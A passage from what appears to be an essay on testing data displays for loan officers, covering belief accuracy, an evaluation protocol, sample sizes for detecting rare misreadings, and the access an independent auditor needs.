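The officers with the bar and the officers in the last row earn the same amount for different reasons. Those in the last row notice every fall, but they revise their estimates too little and approve everyone. Someone who knew this could refuse every applicant these officers put at 18 percent and earn the full $440. These officers need help interpreting the chart, perhaps a printed default rate for each type of line. Officers who miss half the falls need a clearer line, and officers with the bar need a different display.

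The method requires the analyst to know how often each display occurs with each outcome and what the officers want. If they care more about avoiding complaints than about the bank's profit, their sensible choices will look like errors. She should also include the complete file as one of the displays, because the method can't detect the loss of information that is missing from all of them.

### A display that improves decisions and worsens beliefs

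Suppose a trained face looks so alarmed beside every applicant with a falling income that officers estimate that applicant's risk at 90 percent. It looks calm beside everyone else, and officers correctly estimate their risk at 8 percent. The officers refuse the 26 applicants in 100 whose income is falling and approve the other 74, as an ideal reader of the line chart would.

| | No display | Line chart, read correctly | Alarmed face |
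|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per application | $250 | $440 | $440 |
| Average squared penalty for beliefs | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.194 |

Officers decide as well with the face as with the line chart, but the face leaves them with less accurate beliefs about risk than no display would. Without a display, an officer could assume a 15 percent risk for everyone and be closer to the truth.

The false belief becomes expensive when the best decision changes. If collateral cuts the bank's loss on a default to $1,000, lending to applicants with falling incomes becomes worthwhile. An officer who believes that 90 percent will default still refuses them all, which costs the bank $8,000 per 100 applications. A test that included loans with collateral would have revealed the problem before the bank changed its terms.

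### A protocol for the loan display

The bank could combine these checks as follows:

1. Write down the decision, the cost of each error, and the beliefs that officers should hold after seeing the display. Set the pass marks before collecting any data.
2. Change one field of a loan file at a time and measure how the face responds. Then look for very different faces that belong to nearly identical files.
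3. Show people the face alone and ask them to recover the named fields.
4. Recruit officers who have never used the faces, and assign each at random to one of four displays: the file alone, the file with a predicted probability, the file with its own face, or the file with a face from another applicant who has the same predicted decision.
5. Give every group the same past applications, including many that the model gets wrong. Ask for a probability of default and score it with the squared penalty. Have some officers make decisions without stating a probability, in case the question itself makes people more careful.
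6. Add questions about debts and income, and some loans with different terms.
7. Repeat the test after a month of normal use, then once more without the faces.
8. Compare each group with the ideal reader to see where information is lost.

The bank should reject the face if officers' beliefs are less accurate with it than with the file alone, even if profits rise. If the face passes this test but a printed probability does equally well, the bank has little reason to use a face.

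This protocol uses past applications, and the bank knows whether an applicant repaid only if it approved the loan. A display could therefore give officers false beliefs about the kind of people the bank has always refused, and there would be no repayment records to check those beliefs against.

### What testing can miss

Testing with people is slow, so a designer may prefer to use a surrogate, a model that predicts how people would respond. Suppose a display misleads officers in 50 cases out of 1,000. A surrogate that predicts they will read every case correctly will match their beliefs 95 percent of the time but miss all 50 cases in which they were misled. A language model that reads better than people do, like the one Shu and colleagues tried, could easily miss what confuses them. The risk of missing misleading cases is greater if the designer also used the surrogate to train the display,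 because training favours displays that the surrogate scores too highly.

Detecting rare harms also requires large samples. If a display causes a serious misreading once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If a new display doubled that rate, the tester would need roughly 23,500 trials in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Few experiments on charts are nearly that large. The bank would have to search deliberately for dangerous cases and keep watching for them after release.

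A display that passes a test for personal loans would need another test for mortgages, because a good result for one decision may not carry over to another. Kale compares three experiments in which people used charts to judge whether an intervention was worthwhile. One asked whether they would buy it, another offered five options, and the third asked how much they would pay. He warns against comparing the results directly, because the choices, the charts and the stakes all differed.

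The tester's interests can also affect the result. Practice Fusion's pain alerts would have looked successful in a test that counted prescriptions. A vendor can also get a better result without falsifying any answers, by choosing an easy comparison, recruiting experienced users, or leaving out questions on which its display does badly.

### What an outside auditor needs

An independent auditor can avoid some of these problems, but what she can find out depends on what she can see.

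| What the auditor receives | What she can check |
|---|---|
| Finished displays only | Visible design faults |
| The inputs behind them | Wrong values, omissions and selective dates |
| Permission to submit her own inputs | Whether the display responds properly to changes |
| The training objective, rejected designs and sponsorship contracts | What the vendor optimised the display for |
| Outcomes, and users she can recruit | Whether people's beliefs are true |

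Permission to submit her own inputs is especially useful to a reviewer, because a metamorphic test checks how the display changes when the input changes, and she can't do that with saved images. She also needs a record of every version of the display, including any settings that varied by user. Otherwise she might approve a dial that shows 12.5 degrees when a pilot saw one that showed 16.7.

Loan files and medical records contain private information, so the bank or hospital can't simply hand them over to the person testing the display. The tester could work on its premises, or run many of the tests on invented files. Invented files have no real outcomes, though, so they can't be used to check whether a loan officer's estimate of risk was right.

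Officers must be able to answer the evaluator's questions without the bank seeing their individual results, or they may give the answers they think it wants. The bank also shouldn't be able to end her contract or block publication because it dislikes her findings. She should write her questions after the vendor has frozen the display and keep them secret until the test. If the vendor knew them in advance, it could train the display to produce true beliefs on those questions without correcting any false beliefs it creates on others.
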